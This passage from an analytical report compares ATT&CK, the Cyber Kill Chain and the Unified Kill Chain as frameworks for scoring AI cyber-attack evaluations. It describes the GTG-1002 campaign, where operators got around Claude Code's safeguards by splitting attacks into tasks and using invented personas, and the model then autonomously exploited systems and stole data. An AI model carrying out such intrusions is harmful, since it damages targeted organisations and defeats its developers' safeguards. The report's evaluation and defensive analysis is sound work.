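| Defense Evasion (old) | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Stealth | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Defense Impairment | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| Moved to other tactics | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The TA0005 score would rise from 60% to 82% from one year to the next, although the system and its answers are the same. If Defense Impairment were treated as the successor, the score would appear to fall sharply. Neither new score is comparable to the old one, and combining them doesn't quite reproduce it, because four of the tasks have moved elsewhere. If any tasks belong to both tactics, the evaluator would also have to state whether they count twice.

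An evaluator can repair the series by re-sorting the old tasks, but only if they kept the result of every task and not just the 60% figure. It also helps to have recorded a technique for each task, because the published aids for re-sorting work at the level of techniques. D3 Security says that MITRE has issued a crosswalk listing where each technique went, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Get in Sync with ATT&CK* (2025) describes a tool that shows what changed between any two versions.

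Some tasks need human judgement even with these aids. Version 18 had a technique called Exploitation for Defense Evasion, in which an attacker uses a software flaw to get around security measures. MITRE renamed it Exploitation for Stealth and created a separate technique, Exploitation for Defense Impairment. To reclassify an old task that used this technique, the evaluator has to know whether the system was meant to evade the security tool or disable it, and can't tell from a record that reads only "exploit succeeded".

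An evaluator should state the ATT&CK version number alongside the score, because the year of the test is not enough to identify the version. MITRE's *Version History* shows that versions 16, 17 and 18 were each current for part of 2025. MITRE also gives each technique its own version number, and raises the major number when it changes the technique's name, scope or tactics. An evaluator can compare these numbers to quickly find the tasks that need another look.

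Evaluators can also stay with version 18, since MITRE keeps copies of past versions. This keeps their results comparable with earlier ones, but their terms will increasingly differ from everyone else's. Elastic's software, for example, no longer lets users assign new or edited detection rules to categories from version 18 or earlier. For a long-running evaluation, it is probably safest to report both the old category, for continuity, and the new ones.

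The change affected figures published by Guru and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and used version 18 of ATT&CK to classify what the users had asked its models to do. They published the results on 3 June 2026, five weeks after version 19 came out. Defense Evasion was the most common tactic, present in the activity of 84.4% of the users, but that figure has no equivalent in the current version of ATT&CK.

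The technique figures allow a partial conversion, which the tactic figure alone does not. Guru and colleagues found that 64.7% of the users sought help with obfuscated files, which now belong to Stealth, and 54.9% with Impair Defenses, whose successors belong to Defense Impairment. These are minimum shares for the new tactics. Because both groups fall within the 84.4%, at least 35.2% of all the users sought help with both (64.7 + 54.9 − 84.4). The data describe what people asked for, not how well the models did it, but the same arithmetic would apply to test results.

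### Attackers' use of AI in versions 19 and 20

In version 19, MITRE split Defense Evasion and added techniques that describe attackers' use of AI. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* describes these techniques in full.

Query Public AI Services (T1682) covers attackers who use services such as chatbots to research a target. They might ask for an organisation's structure and business relationships, the technologies it uses, or damaging information about a person that they could use for extortion. Generate Content (T1683) covers producing material to deceive people, with one sub-technique for written content and another for audio and video. Examples include phishing messages in the victim's own language, false job advertisements and synthetic voices. The technique excludes malicious code, which MITRE files under Develop Capabilities. The catalogue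 also has an entry called Artificial Intelligence, which covers gaining access to AI tools.

An attacker uses the Generate Content technique whether they write a phishing email by hand, pay somebody else to write it or have a model produce it. D3 Security sums up this approach as tracking "the behavior, not the tool". This makes sense for a defender, who has to deal with the email whoever wrote it. But AI evaluators can learn little about AI from the number of reported uses of Generate Content unless they also read the procedures.

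MITRE added AI-related malware and a campaign in the same release. D3 Security describes LAMEHUG, which researchers associate with APT28, as the first malware documented to query a large language model during live operations. In the campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to do much of the work of breaking into organisations. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* says the campaign took place in September 2025 and affected about 30 technology, financial, chemical and government organisations. MITRE attributes it to GTG-1002, a group probably linked to China. The human operators divided the attacks into separate tasks and used invented personas to get around the model's safeguards. VentureBeat reports that Claude Code carried out 80 to 90% of tactical operations autonomously.

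MITRE's page on the campaign lists what Claude Code did under ordinary technique names. Claude Code researched ways to exploit a flaw in a server, wrote a payload and developed a complete exploit chain (Develop Capabilities: Exploits). It also collected credentials and system configurations (Data from Local System) and organised the stolen data into text files before the data left the network (Local Data Staging). These records are useful to evaluators because they show an AI system carrying out particular techniques against real targets. They don't give a success rate, because nobody outside the operation knows how many attempts failed unnoticed.

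Guru and colleagues argue that a list of techniques doesn't show what made GTG-1002 dangerous. They gave it the maximum score of 100 on their risk scale, though it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics and several low-risk users in their data had used more than 30 techniques. They think the difference was that Claude Code chained the techniques together and chose its next steps with little human involvement. ATT&CK had a place for all 13,873 actions they recorded, but no entry for the coordination between actions. They want MITRE to add categories that span the existing ones, and by June they were discussing this with MITRE.

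Anthropic designed the risk scale, and it is new, so the score of 100 is weak evidence by itself. But the gap is real and follows from how ATT&CK works. Tactics describe goals and techniques describe actions, so neither covers choosing the next action. MITRE also deliberately gave the tactics no fixed order, so the matrix has no natural place to record that a system moved from one tactic to another unaided. The AI techniques in version 19 do not fill this gap, because they cover research and written or audio-visual content.

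In its October release notes for version 20, MITRE announces further "AI-focused and AI-enabled" Enterprise techniques and a new campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. According to VentureBeat, Gambit Security found the breach while testing new ways to search for intruders. VentureBeat describes the breach as the second publicly disclosed attack carried out with Claude in less than a year.

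## The Unified Kill Chain and its eighteen phases

The Unified Kill Chain is Pols's attempt to combine the order of the Cyber Kill Chain with ATT&CK's detail about what happens inside a network. It has 18 phases, listed in the order they typically occur, and an attacker can skip or repeat any of them.

*From Moonlight Maze to Solarwinds*, a Finnish master's thesis (Hönö, 2023), later used the model to record attacks by three hacking groups linked to the Russian state. Readers can use these additional cases to check some of Pols's conclusions.

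### Malone's three chains

Pols began with a literature review, looking for phases that other authors had added to Lockheed Martin's seven. One source was *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency*, a 2016 conference talk by Sean Malone, who simulated attacks for clients of the security firm FusionX. Malone relabelled the Lockheed Martin model a "perimeter breach kill chain" and added two more chains after it. In the internal chain, the intruder works through the company's network towards the target systems. In the target manipulation chain, the intruder learns how those systems work and makes them do something harmful, such as redirecting queued wire transfers or changing the chemicals added to a water supply.

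Malone also estimated how long each new stage takes:

| Chain | Stage | Time required |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Internal reconnaissance | 1 to 2 weeks or more |
| Internal | Internal exploitation | 2 days |
| Internal | Enterprise privilege escalation | 1 to 3 days |
| Internal | Lateral movement | 4 hours |
| Target manipulation | Target reconnaissance | 1 week to 3 months |
| Target manipulation | Target exploitation | 1 hour |
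| Target manipulation | Weaponization | 1 week to 3 months |
| Target manipulation | Installation | 1 hour |
| Target manipulation | Execution | 1 second |

The slides give no data behind these figures, which are best read as one practitioner's experience. They still show that the stages of a chain can take very different amounts of time. Almost all the time in the target manipulation chain is spent studying the systems and building malware for them, which may mean copying the target's environment in a lab and reverse engineering its software.

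Malone used the times to set defenders the goal of finding and removing intruders before they reach their objective. Both chains together take at least three weeks, so a company that matched the 14-day median detection time in Mandiant's 2025 figures would often be fast enough. It wouldn't be fast enough if the attacker, human or AI, could do the research in an afternoon.

In Malone's expanded model, reconnaissance and exploitation each appear three times, once per chain, and weaponization and installation each appear twice. Pols has a single Exploitation phase that an attacker can return to, but he uses separate phases for researching the target from outside (Reconnaissance) and exploring the network from inside (Discovery).

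### Testing the draft on real attacks

Pols then tried his draft on attacks and revised it. The first three cases came from the red team at Fox-IT, a Dutch security company. A red team is a group of hackers that organisations hire to attack them realistically. BSidesLV's conference biography *Paul Pols* lists him as a technical lead in Fox-IT's team of ethical hackers. After these three cases, he applied the model to attacks by the Russian group APT28.

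The two kinds of case have opposite weaknesses. Red-team members can report everything they did, including what the client never noticed, but they work under a contract and may not attack as a spy would. APT28 is a real adversary, but researchers know its attacks mostly from security companies' reports, which cover only what the investigators found.

The model is a template for two kinds of record. An attack-specific kill chain lists the phases of one attack in the order they happened. An actor-specific kill chain describes how a particular group usually works, so that likely victims can prepare for that group.

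### The phases and their loops

The phases fall into three groups, which the 2022 edition of Pols's white paper calls In, Through and Out. Packt's *The Unified Kill Chain* uses the longer names Initial Foothold, Network Propagation and Action on Objectives. The definitions below follow Hönö's summary of the white paper:

| Group | No. | Phase | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | 1 | Reconnaissance | Researches, identifies and selects targets |
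| In | 2 | Resource Development | Sets up the infrastructure that the attack needs |
| In | 3 | Delivery | Gets a weaponized object into the target's environment |
| In | 4 | Social Engineering | Manipulates people into doing something unsafe |
| In | 5 | Exploitation | Exploits vulnerabilities in systems, possibly to run code |
| In | 6 | Persistence | Gains lasting access to a system |
| In | 7 | Defense Evasion | Avoids detection or other defences |
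| In | 8 | Command & Control | Communicates with controlled systems |
| Through | 9 | Pivoting | Tunnels traffic through a controlled system to others not yet controlled |
| Through | 10 | Discovery | Learns about a system and those around it |
| Through | 11 | Privilege Escalation | Gains higher permissions on a system or network |
| Through | 12 | Execution | Runs code on a controlled system |
| Through | 13 | Credential Access | Obtains further credentials |
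| Through | 14 | Lateral Movement | Gains control of other systems |
| Out | 15 | Collection | Identifies and gathers data |
| Out | 16 | Exfiltration | Removes the data from the network |
| Out | 17 | Impact | Manipulates, interrupts or destroys systems or data |
| Out | 18 | Objectives | Pursues the wider social and technical aims behind the attack |

Each group of phases is a loop. An attacker whose first email fails can change the attachment or the recipient and repeat the In phases until they gain access. If the first machine already holds what the attacker wants, they go straight to the Out phases. Otherwise they repeat the Through phases, perhaps stealing a password, moving to another machine and exploring from there, until they have enough access. They then repeat the Out phases until they achieve the objective.

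Hönö reconstructed 13 of APT28's attack chains from public reports. In four of them, the group made contact with the infected machine, delivered more malware, and then collected and exfiltrated data without needing much else.

The phase numbers are only a rough guide to timing. Execution is phase 12, in the Through group, but in all 13 chains APT28 ran code before it first reached Command & Control, phase 8, because malware has to run before it can contact anyone. Treating the three groups as strict periods would wrongly place the first execution of malware after the break-in.

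### Why Pols added four phases

Pols gave Social Engineering its own phase to make the user's role explicit, whereas Lockheed Martin's model counts tricking a user as exploitation. Separating the two also makes each category more coherent, which a capability taxonomy needs. Hönö's cases support the addition, as all 13 APT28 chains include social engineering, often together with an exploit.

Pivoting marks the choke points of an attack. Companies divide their networks so that an ordinary office computer can't connect directly to more sensitive systems, such as the servers holding the most sensitive data. An intruder can get around this by controlling a machine that is allowed to talk to both sides and sending traffic through it. APT28 had a program for this, which Hönö identifies as Xtunnel. Pivoting gives the attacker a path to another machine, and Lateral Movement gives control of that machine.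 The distinction is useful to a defender who can close the path, but the two actions often happen so close together that reports don't separate them.

The Impact phase lets the Unified Kill Chain cover sabotage as well as theft, as the tactic of the same name does in ATT&CK. It largely overlaps with Malone's target manipulation.

Pols used the Objectives phase to separate what an attacker does to a computer from what the attacker hopes to achieve in the world. APT28 has leaked stolen information to further its political aims, and researchers suspect that one of its operations helped the Russian military locate units in Ukraine. Copying the files or the coordinates is Collection, and the political or military advantage is the objective. Technical reports seldom reveal the objective. Hönö could identify it in only one of 39 chains across the three groups, although the reports as a whole showed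 that the groups had a general interest in sensitive information.

### One action, one label

Many actions fit several phases. For example, an intruder who exploits a software flaw to become an administrator has carried out both Exploitation and Privilege Escalation. Pols's rule in such cases is to label the action by its most specific purpose. This action counts as Privilege Escalation because flaws can be exploited for many purposes, and here the intruder did it to gain higher rights.

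Under the same rule, APT28's use of the EternalBlue exploit to get from one machine to others counts as Lateral Movement. ATT&CK's multiple tags preserve more information but make it harder to write an attack down as a single sequence.

Analysts still have to work out the purpose of each action. Hönö's thesis lists Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords, under Privilege Escalation, Credential Access and Lateral Movement. This is consistent, because an attacker might use a stolen password for any of those purposes. But an analyst couldn't tell which label is right from an incident report that mentions only the tool. In two of Hönö's APT28 chains, Privilege Escalation comes immediately after Exploitation. Each pair of labels could record two separate actions, or one action that Pols would have labelled once.

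The rule also changes what a phase total means. If an AI system exploited ten flaws, four of them to gain higher privileges and three to reach other machines, only the other three would be counted under Exploitation. To judge how well the system exploits software, a reader would have to look at three phases.

### The attackers who skipped phases

Pols's main finding was that attackers bypassed phases, in both the red-team cases and the APT28 attacks. This contradicts a central assumption of the Cyber Kill Chain, that an attack has to succeed at every phase in a fixed order. He concluded that an attacker who bypasses a phase also bypasses the defences attached to it, so stopping attacks at the earliest possible point isn't a sufficient strategy. He recommended several layers of defence, with most attention to the phases that occur often or that the attacker's route depends on.

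Suppose an attacker has two independent ways into a company, a malicious document that works 30% of the time and a fake login page that works 20% of the time. The chance that at least one works is 44% (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). A patch that makes the document harmless breaks the document's chain, as Hutchins and colleagues would predict, but the attacker still has a 20% chance of getting in through the login page.

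One of Hönö's chains contains this second route. It comes from the 2018 US indictment of Viktor Netyksho and 11 others over the hacking of Democratic Party organisations. In phase numbers, the attack runs 1-2-3-4-13-12-8-13-11-14-9-15-16-7-18. After the usual preparation, the group sent phishing messages and obtained credentials (13), which gave it access without an exploit. It then ran code (12) and opened a control channel (8). It later stole more credentials, gained privileges, moved to other machines and pivoted before taking the data out. Exploitation, Persistence, Discovery and Impact don't appear.

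The other chains are just as incomplete. None contains all 18 phases, and the number of different phases in each ranges from 7 to 14. Counting the entries in Hönö's table gives the following totals:

| Phases | APT28 chains containing them (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Resource Development, Delivery, Social Engineering, Command & Control, Execution | 13 |
| Collection, Exfiltration | 12 |
| Defense Evasion | 11 |
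| Exploitation, Persistence | 9 |
| Privilege Escalation | 6 |
| Discovery | 5 |
| Reconnaissance, Credential Access, Lateral Movement | 2 |
| Pivoting, Objectives | 1 |
| Impact | 0 |

These figures need some care. Reconnaissance appears in only two chains, but APT28 can hardly have written targeted emails to people it had never looked up. The investigators probably just didn't see the research. An empty phase can therefore mean that the attacker skipped it, or that nobody recorded it. The errors also go the other way, because Hönö sometimes added Persistence or Defense Evasion when a report named malware known to do those things, even if the report didn't mention them. (The table also has an Exploitation entry for one attack that the accompanying text counts among those that needed no exploit.)

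Whether an attack skipped a phase sometimes depends on where Pols drew the boundaries between phases. In three of the 13 chains, the attackers persuaded the victim to run the malware, and no exploit appears. These attacks bypassed Exploitation as Pols defines it, but not under Lockheed Martin's broader definition. The Netyksho case is better evidence against the older model, because the attackers used stolen credentials to get in and ran their code afterwards.

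The order of the phases also varies. Turla, another of the groups in Hönö's study, once registered an expired internet address that a common piece of malware was still trying to contact. The victims were already infected when Turla obtained the resource it needed to control them, so Delivery came before Resource Development. In other attacks, Turla placed code on websites that its targets visited and used it to identify visitors' devices, so Discovery came before any foothold.

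Pols studied only three exercises by the security firm he worked for and the attacks of one state group. His thesis was a modest project, worth 15 European study credits, or a quarter of a full-time academic year. But he was testing the claim that attackers *must* complete every phase, and one well-documented exception is enough to refute it. His small sample is a much weaker basis for saying how often attackers skip each phase, which order is typical, or whether 18 phases are enough for criminals, insiders and other states' spies.

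Hönö's study only partly fills these gaps. It adds two groups and many more reports, but all three groups are Russian and mostly steal information. It also relies on publications by security companies, which have products to sell and often describe malware rather than whole incidents. For APT28, Hönö read 45 publications and looked for the longest and most complete chains, so the sample probably makes the typical record look more complete than it is.

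The idea that an attack can skip phases also predates Pols. By 2013 the security company Mandiant had published an eight-stage model in which, according to Hönö, some stages can be skipped and others repeat in a loop. Pols added a longer list of phases and a systematic comparison with attacks. *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* (2021) calls the result "the most comprehensive kill chain-based model" and cites its flexibility as a strength, but notes that such models only describe attacks and can't detect them on their own.

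Even so, Pols has no separate phase for the strategic decision to attack or for the end state, in which the attackers quietly withdraw or stay in the network to await another mission. Hönö cites a 2022 model by Martti Lehto that includes both.

### Names that changed and one that hasn't

Older descriptions of the model call phase 2 Weaponization, Lockheed Martin's term. The 2022 white paper calls it Resource Development, after an ATT&CK tactic that didn't yet exist when Pols proposed his model. The newer name better fits attackers who don't build a payload, because MITRE's *Resource Development* includes creating, buying or stealing infrastructure, accounts and capabilities, such as registering a web address for a fake login page. Hönö also uses the phase for malware development. A test labelled "Weaponization" and one labelled "Resource Development" may therefore cover quite different work,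 even if both refer to phase 2 of the Unified Kill Chain.

Phase 7 in the 2022 white paper is Defense Evasion, which MITRE split into Stealth and Defense Impairment in ATT&CK in April 2026. Pols does not appear to have published a version that reflects the split. An analyst can easily convert either ATT&CK label to phase 7, but can't tell which of the two applies from a record that gives only "phase 7".

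## Which phases each framework merges, splits or omits

The Cyber Kill Chain has 7 categories, ATT&CK has 15 and the Unified Kill Chain has 18, although all three cover roughly the same intrusion. The table below shows how their categories correspond. It follows the published definitions, using version 20 of ATT&CK and the 2022 edition of the Unified Kill Chain. A dash means the framework has no category for that activity.

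| Cyber Kill Chain | ATT&CK | Unified Kill Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | 1 Reconnaissance |
| Weaponization | Resource Development | 2 Resource Development |
| Delivery | Initial Access | 3 Delivery |
| Exploitation | Initial Access, Stealth | 4 Social Engineering |
| Exploitation | Initial Access, Execution | 5 Exploitation |
| Installation | Persistence | 6 Persistence |
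| – | Stealth, Defense Impairment | 7 Defense Evasion |
| Command and control | Command and Control | 8 Command & Control |
| Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement (in part) | 9 Pivoting |
| Actions on objectives | Discovery | 10 Discovery |
| Actions on objectives | Privilege Escalation | 11 Privilege Escalation |
| Exploitation on the first machine, actions on objectives afterwards | Execution | 12 Execution |
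| Actions on objectives | Credential Access | 13 Credential Access |
| Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement | 14 Lateral Movement |
| Actions on objectives | Collection | 15 Collection |
| Actions on objectives | Exfiltration | 16 Exfiltration |
| Actions on objectives | Impact | 17 Impact |
| Actions on objectives | – | 18 Objectives |

Pols drew on ATT&CK for the Unified Kill Chain, and the two frameworks share twelve category names. ATT&CK's other three tactics are Initial Access, Stealth and Defense Impairment. The Unified Kill Chain's other six phases are Delivery, Social Engineering, Exploitation, Defense Evasion, Pivoting and Objectives. Only two names, Reconnaissance and Command and Control, appear in all three frameworks.

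### The seventh phase and everything in it

Ten of the 18 rows have actions on objectives in the left-hand column, although Hutchins and colleagues' definition of that phase doesn't mention discovery, credential theft or privilege escalation. Those activities fall under it because they usually happen once the attacker has a working control channel, and it is the only phase in the chain after that point.

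The Cyber Kill Chain divides an attacker's actions more finely on the first machine than on later ones. Running code on the first machine, installing a backdoor and opening a command-and-control channel count as three separate phases. If the attacker then does the same on a second machine, all three steps fall under a single phase, actions on objectives.

MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for the GTG-1002 campaign, which attackers carried out largely with Claude Code. Based on the crosswalk, an analyst using the Cyber Kill Chain would report 14 of these under one heading, actions on objectives: six ways of exploring the network, four of gathering data, two uses of stolen accounts, one theft of credentials and one exfiltration.

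Attackers also use AI unevenly across the activities that the Cyber Kill Chain groups under actions on objectives. Guru and colleagues found that 55.9% of the 832 banned accounts in their study used models to gather data from local systems, but only 6.5% used them for lateral movement. These figures reflect what the account holders wanted to do as well as what the models could do, but a single figure for the whole phase would still hide the large gap between the two activities.

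### Three ways of dividing the break-in

ATT&CK is coarser than the Unified Kill Chain mainly at Initial Access. MITRE defines this tactic by its result, getting into the network, so it covers phishing emails, attacks on flawed web servers and log-ins with stolen passwords. The Unified Kill Chain instead divides the break-in by method, into Delivery, Social Engineering and Exploitation.

Pols's categories are more coherent, but one success can count under several of them. An AI system that sends a convincing email with a malicious attachment has performed Delivery, Social Engineering and, if the attachment contains an exploit, Exploitation. Hönö found both Delivery and Social Engineering in every APT28 attack, so neither label added information to the other in that sample.

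MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) describes an ATT&CK technique, added in April 2026, that falls under Stealth rather than Initial Access. It covers persuading people to reset a password, approve a payment, disclose information or run a malicious program. MITRE seems to have placed it there because such requests look like ordinary business and leave few technical traces. This makes sense for a team trying to detect the attack, but in an AI evaluation, a system that is good at deceiving a help desk could get a higher Stealth score even if it is bad at hiding on a computer.

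The Cyber Kill Chain counts tricking users as exploitation, while the Unified Kill Chain makes social engineering a separate phase. An evaluator converting an old exploitation score from the first to the second would therefore have to go back to the individual tasks. Converting the score to ATT&CK's Initial Access tactic is no easier, because that tactic also includes delivery.

### Preparing, staying and hiding

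Weaponization and Resource Development share a row, but weaponization is much narrower because it covers only packaging a trojan with an exploit. Of the preparations MITRE lists for GTG-1002, developing an exploit comes close to weaponization, but operating servers, obtaining open-source hacking tools and getting access to Claude Code do not.

Even malware development fits weaponization imperfectly, because an attacker has to have a trojan before packaging it. Develop Capabilities, the part of Resource Development that includes writing malware, was the most common family of techniques in Guru and colleagues' data. It appeared in the activity of 574 of the 832 accounts, and 560 of those 574 used models for malware development. Putting all 560 under weaponization would stretch the original definition, but leaving them out would omit one of the main things attackers ask AI for.

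ATT&CK's Persistence tactic is also broader than the Kill Chain's Installation phase. Installation requires a trojan or backdoor on the victim's machine, while Persistence includes any action, access or configuration change that helps an attacker keep access through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. Attackers can do this without installing anything, for example by changing an account's permissions. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude Code created a new local account to allow later access.

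The Cyber Kill Chain has no phase for hiding. Disguising a payload belongs to weaponization, and encrypting stolen data belongs to actions on objectives. An evaluator could test both and still have nowhere to report how well the system hides. The Unified Kill Chain has one phase for hiding, Defense Evasion, while ATT&CK has had two tactics since MITRE separated hiding from damaging security tools.

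### Pivoting and Objectives

ATT&CK includes pivoting under its Lateral Movement tactic, not as a separate tactic. MITRE's definition of Lateral Movement, which the security firm Glexia reproduces, includes "pivoting through multiple systems and accounts" on the way to a target. Pols uses "pivoting" more narrowly, to mean sending traffic through a machine the attacker controls to one they don't yet control.

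Pivoting in this narrower sense falls between two ATT&CK tactics. Lateral Movement techniques let an attacker enter and control another machine. Command and Control techniques let an attacker communicate with systems already under their control, according to MITRE's definition as reproduced by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. A tunnel to a machine that the attacker can reach but not yet enter fits neither tactic completely. It is still an achievement, because it may get the attacker past the boundary around a company's most sensitive systems.

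ATT&CK has no tactic equivalent to the Unified Kill Chain's Objectives phase. The nearest is Impact, which covers only harm to systems and data. If an attacker wants to influence an election with stolen emails, ATT&CK has categories for collecting and exfiltrating the emails, but none for the influence. In the Cyber Kill Chain, Hutchins and colleagues put the attacker's goal and the actions that serve it into the same phase.

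The missing tactic matters less in a test than in an investigation. An investigator may not know what the attacker wanted, whereas an evaluator usually chooses the objective and gives it to the AI system at the start. The evaluator can measure whether the system reaches that objective, but learns little from the fact that it has one. An evaluator who uses all 18 phases would therefore have to decide what, if anything, a score for Objectives means.

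### One stolen password, coded three ways

Suppose an attacker already has an employee's password and uses it to log in to a company's network. The attacker looks around and finds an administrator's credentials in a script in a shared folder. With these, the attacker logs in to a file server, gathers documents and copies them out over the existing connection. The attacker doesn't send an email, exploit a software flaw or install malware at any point.

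| Step | Cyber Kill Chain | ATT&CK | Unified Kill Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in with the stolen password | No good fit | Initial Access | No good fit |
| Look around | Actions on objectives | Discovery | Discovery |
| Find the administrator's credentials | Actions on objectives | Credential Access | Credential Access |
| Log in to the file server | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement, Privilege Escalation | Lateral Movement |
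| Gather the documents | Actions on objectives | Collection | Collection |
| Copy them out | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration | Exfiltration |

In the Cyber Kill Chain, the attacker's first log-in is closer to command and control than to delivery or exploitation, because the attacker can now work inside the network. It isn't delivery, because the attacker sends no weapon, and it isn't really exploitation, because it triggers none of the attacker's code. It doesn't fully match command and control either. Hutchins and colleagues describe a compromised machine connecting outwards to its controller, but here the attacker connects inwards through the normal log-in. The attacker has the "hands on the keyboard" access that they place at the end of phase six, without having completed the first five.

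ATT&CK handles the log-in best, classifying it as Initial Access through the technique Valid Accounts, although the correct tactic depends on what the log-in was for. In MITRE's examples, the hacking group Akira has used stolen remote-access credentials to enter networks, Volt Typhoon relies on valid credentials mainly for persistence, and Axiom has used compromised administrator accounts to escalate privileges.

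The log-in to the file server gives the attacker both access to another machine and higher privileges, so it can count as both Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. The Valid Accounts technique has no Lateral Movement tag, although MITRE's examples repeatedly describe attackers using stolen accounts to move between machines. An analyst would also add a technique such as Remote Services, which covers logging in to another machine remotely, to record the movement.

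The Unified Kill Chain lets an attack skip Delivery, Social Engineering and Exploitation, but an analyst still has to decide which phase the log-in belongs to. Credential Access describes obtaining a password, which in this example happened before the attack began. Lateral Movement describes gaining control of other systems, but the attacker doesn't control a first one yet. Persistence could fit if the password keeps working, but the immediate purpose was to get in. Pols's rule of choosing the most specific purpose doesn't help much here, because "getting in" describes a whole group of phases.

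An analyst could classify the log-in as Exploitation by treating the company's reliance on a password alone as a vulnerability, which the NCSC's definition is broad enough to allow. But then an AI system that only typed a working password would get credit in the same category as one that found and exploited a flaw in the log-in software.

Hönö faced much the same problem when coding the Netyksho case. MITRE records APT28's log-in to the network of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee under Valid Accounts. Hönö's sequence goes directly from Credential Access to Execution, so it has phases for the password theft and the code that ran afterwards, but not for the log-in between them.

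The coding in the table leaves six of the seven Kill Chain phases empty. It also leaves eight of the 15 ATT&CK tactics empty: Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Execution, Persistence, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Command and Control, and Impact. In the Unified Kill Chain, 13 of the 18 phases are empty. Privilege Escalation is one of them because the attacker's rise to administrator is coded only as Lateral Movement.

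Some of those blanks are debatable. The connection could count as Command and Control under ATT&CK's definition, and using a real employee's account could count as Stealth. If the attacker bought the password, the purchase would belong to Resource Development.

The attack succeeded completely, so none of the blanks is a failure. But if an evaluator entered a zero for each blank, the attack would score 14% in the Cyber Kill Chain (1 of 7), 47% in ATT&CK (7 of 15) and 28% in the Unified Kill Chain (5 of 18). Evaluators therefore have to record "not needed" separately from "tried and failed".

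A phase can also be blank because the coder lacked evidence of it. Guru and colleagues assign GTG-1002 three techniques that don't appear in MITRE's list for the same campaign: logging in to other machines remotely, exploiting services on them, and compressing or encrypting collected data. MITRE's summary mentions lateral movement, but its list contains no Lateral Movement technique. The two records probably differ because Guru and colleagues work at Anthropic and had access to the attackers' accounts, whereas MITRE cites public reports.

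It is realistic to test how well an AI can use stolen passwords. MITRE records that attackers used harvested credentials in the GTG-1002 campaign, and that the attackers who breached Mexican government systems had Claude Code log in to victims' machines and services with compromised accounts. An evaluation limited to exploits and malware would miss this part of both attacks.

### The number of categories as a hidden weight

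People often want a single figure, and the simplest way to get one is to average the category scores. Suppose an AI agent scores 0.9 in every preparation category, 0.5 in every category for gaining a foothold and 0.2 in every later category.

The crosswalk gives one way to sort the categories into preparation, foothold and "later". Preparation is the first two rows. "Later" is actions on objectives and everything listed opposite it, including all of Execution. The foothold covers the remaining four Kill Chain phases (delivery to command and control), five ATT&CK tactics (Initial Access, Persistence, Stealth, Defense Impairment, and Command and Control) and six Unified Kill Chain phases (Delivery to Command & Control).

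| Framework | Preparation | Foothold | Later | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Kill Chain | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.57 |
| ATT&CK | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0.39 |
| Unified Kill Chain | 2 | 6 | 10 | 0.38 |

For the Cyber Kill Chain, the calculation is (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2) / 7 = 0.57. The agent and its abilities are the same in every row, but the average falls because later work accounts for one of seven phases in the Cyber Kill Chain (14%), eight of 15 in ATT&CK (53%) and ten of 18 in the Unified Kill Chain (56%). Those percentages follow from how finely each framework's designers divided different parts of an attack, not from a judgement about what makes an attacker dangerous.

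The phases could reasonably be sorted in other ways. Code usually has to run before an attacker has a foothold, so Execution could move to the earlier group, which would make the average 0.41 for ATT&CK and 0.39 for the Unified Kill Chain. Attackers also hide throughout an intrusion, so an evaluator might instead leave Execution where it is and move Stealth, Defense Impairment and Defense Evasion to the later group. The averages would then be 0.35 and 0.36, which reverses the two frameworks' order, so the small difference between them means very little.

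The gap between the Cyber Kill Chain and the other two frameworks depends less on how the phases are classified. Even if installation and command and control both counted as later work, the Kill Chain average would be 0.49. That is still well above the other two, because two of the Kill Chain's seven phases are preparation.

The choice of framework can also change which of two systems looks more capable. Suppose a second agent is poor at preparation but good inside a network, scoring 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. With the original sorting, the results are:

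| Framework | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Kill Chain | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| ATT&CK | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Unified Kill Chain | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The first agent scores higher than the second under the Cyber Kill Chain, but lower under MITRE ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain. A company deciding which model needs stronger safeguards could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test results, depending on which framework it used.

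The weighting also affects how large an improvement looks. If the first agent's score for work inside networks tripled from 0.2 to 0.6, its average would increase by 0.06 in the Cyber Kill Chain, 0.21 in ATT&CK and 0.22 in the Unified Kill Chain. Someone watching only the Cyber Kill Chain average might easily overlook the improvement.

Multiplying the scores is worse. The product is the chance of completing an attack only if every category is a required step and success at each step is independent of success at the others. Multiplying would give the first agent about a 1% chance of completing an attack under the Cyber Kill Chain, about one in 15 million under ATT&CK, and about one in 770 million under the Unified Kill Chain. These figures are absurd, because the stolen-password attack needs fewer than half the categories in any of the three frameworks.

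Averaging over techniques instead of tactics doesn't remove the problem. Before MITRE split Defense Evasion, one edition of the matrix listed 47 techniques under that tactic and 9 under Lateral Movement. If every technique had equal weight, Defense Evasion would count more than five times as much as Lateral Movement. The first agent's average would be 0.37, counting each technique once for every tactic it appears under.

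Those weights don't seem to reflect danger either. Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. The 54 accounts that used AI for it had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, against 46.8 for the whole group. This evidence is partly circular, because the risk scale gives lateral movement a high weight, but that weight was at least chosen deliberately, based on a view about harm. An evaluator who needs a single figure should choose the weights openly in the same way, and publish the separate scores so that readers can try other weights.

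### Planning, changing course and coordination

All three frameworks describe what attackers do to people, computers and data, but none has a phase or tactic for deciding what to do next.

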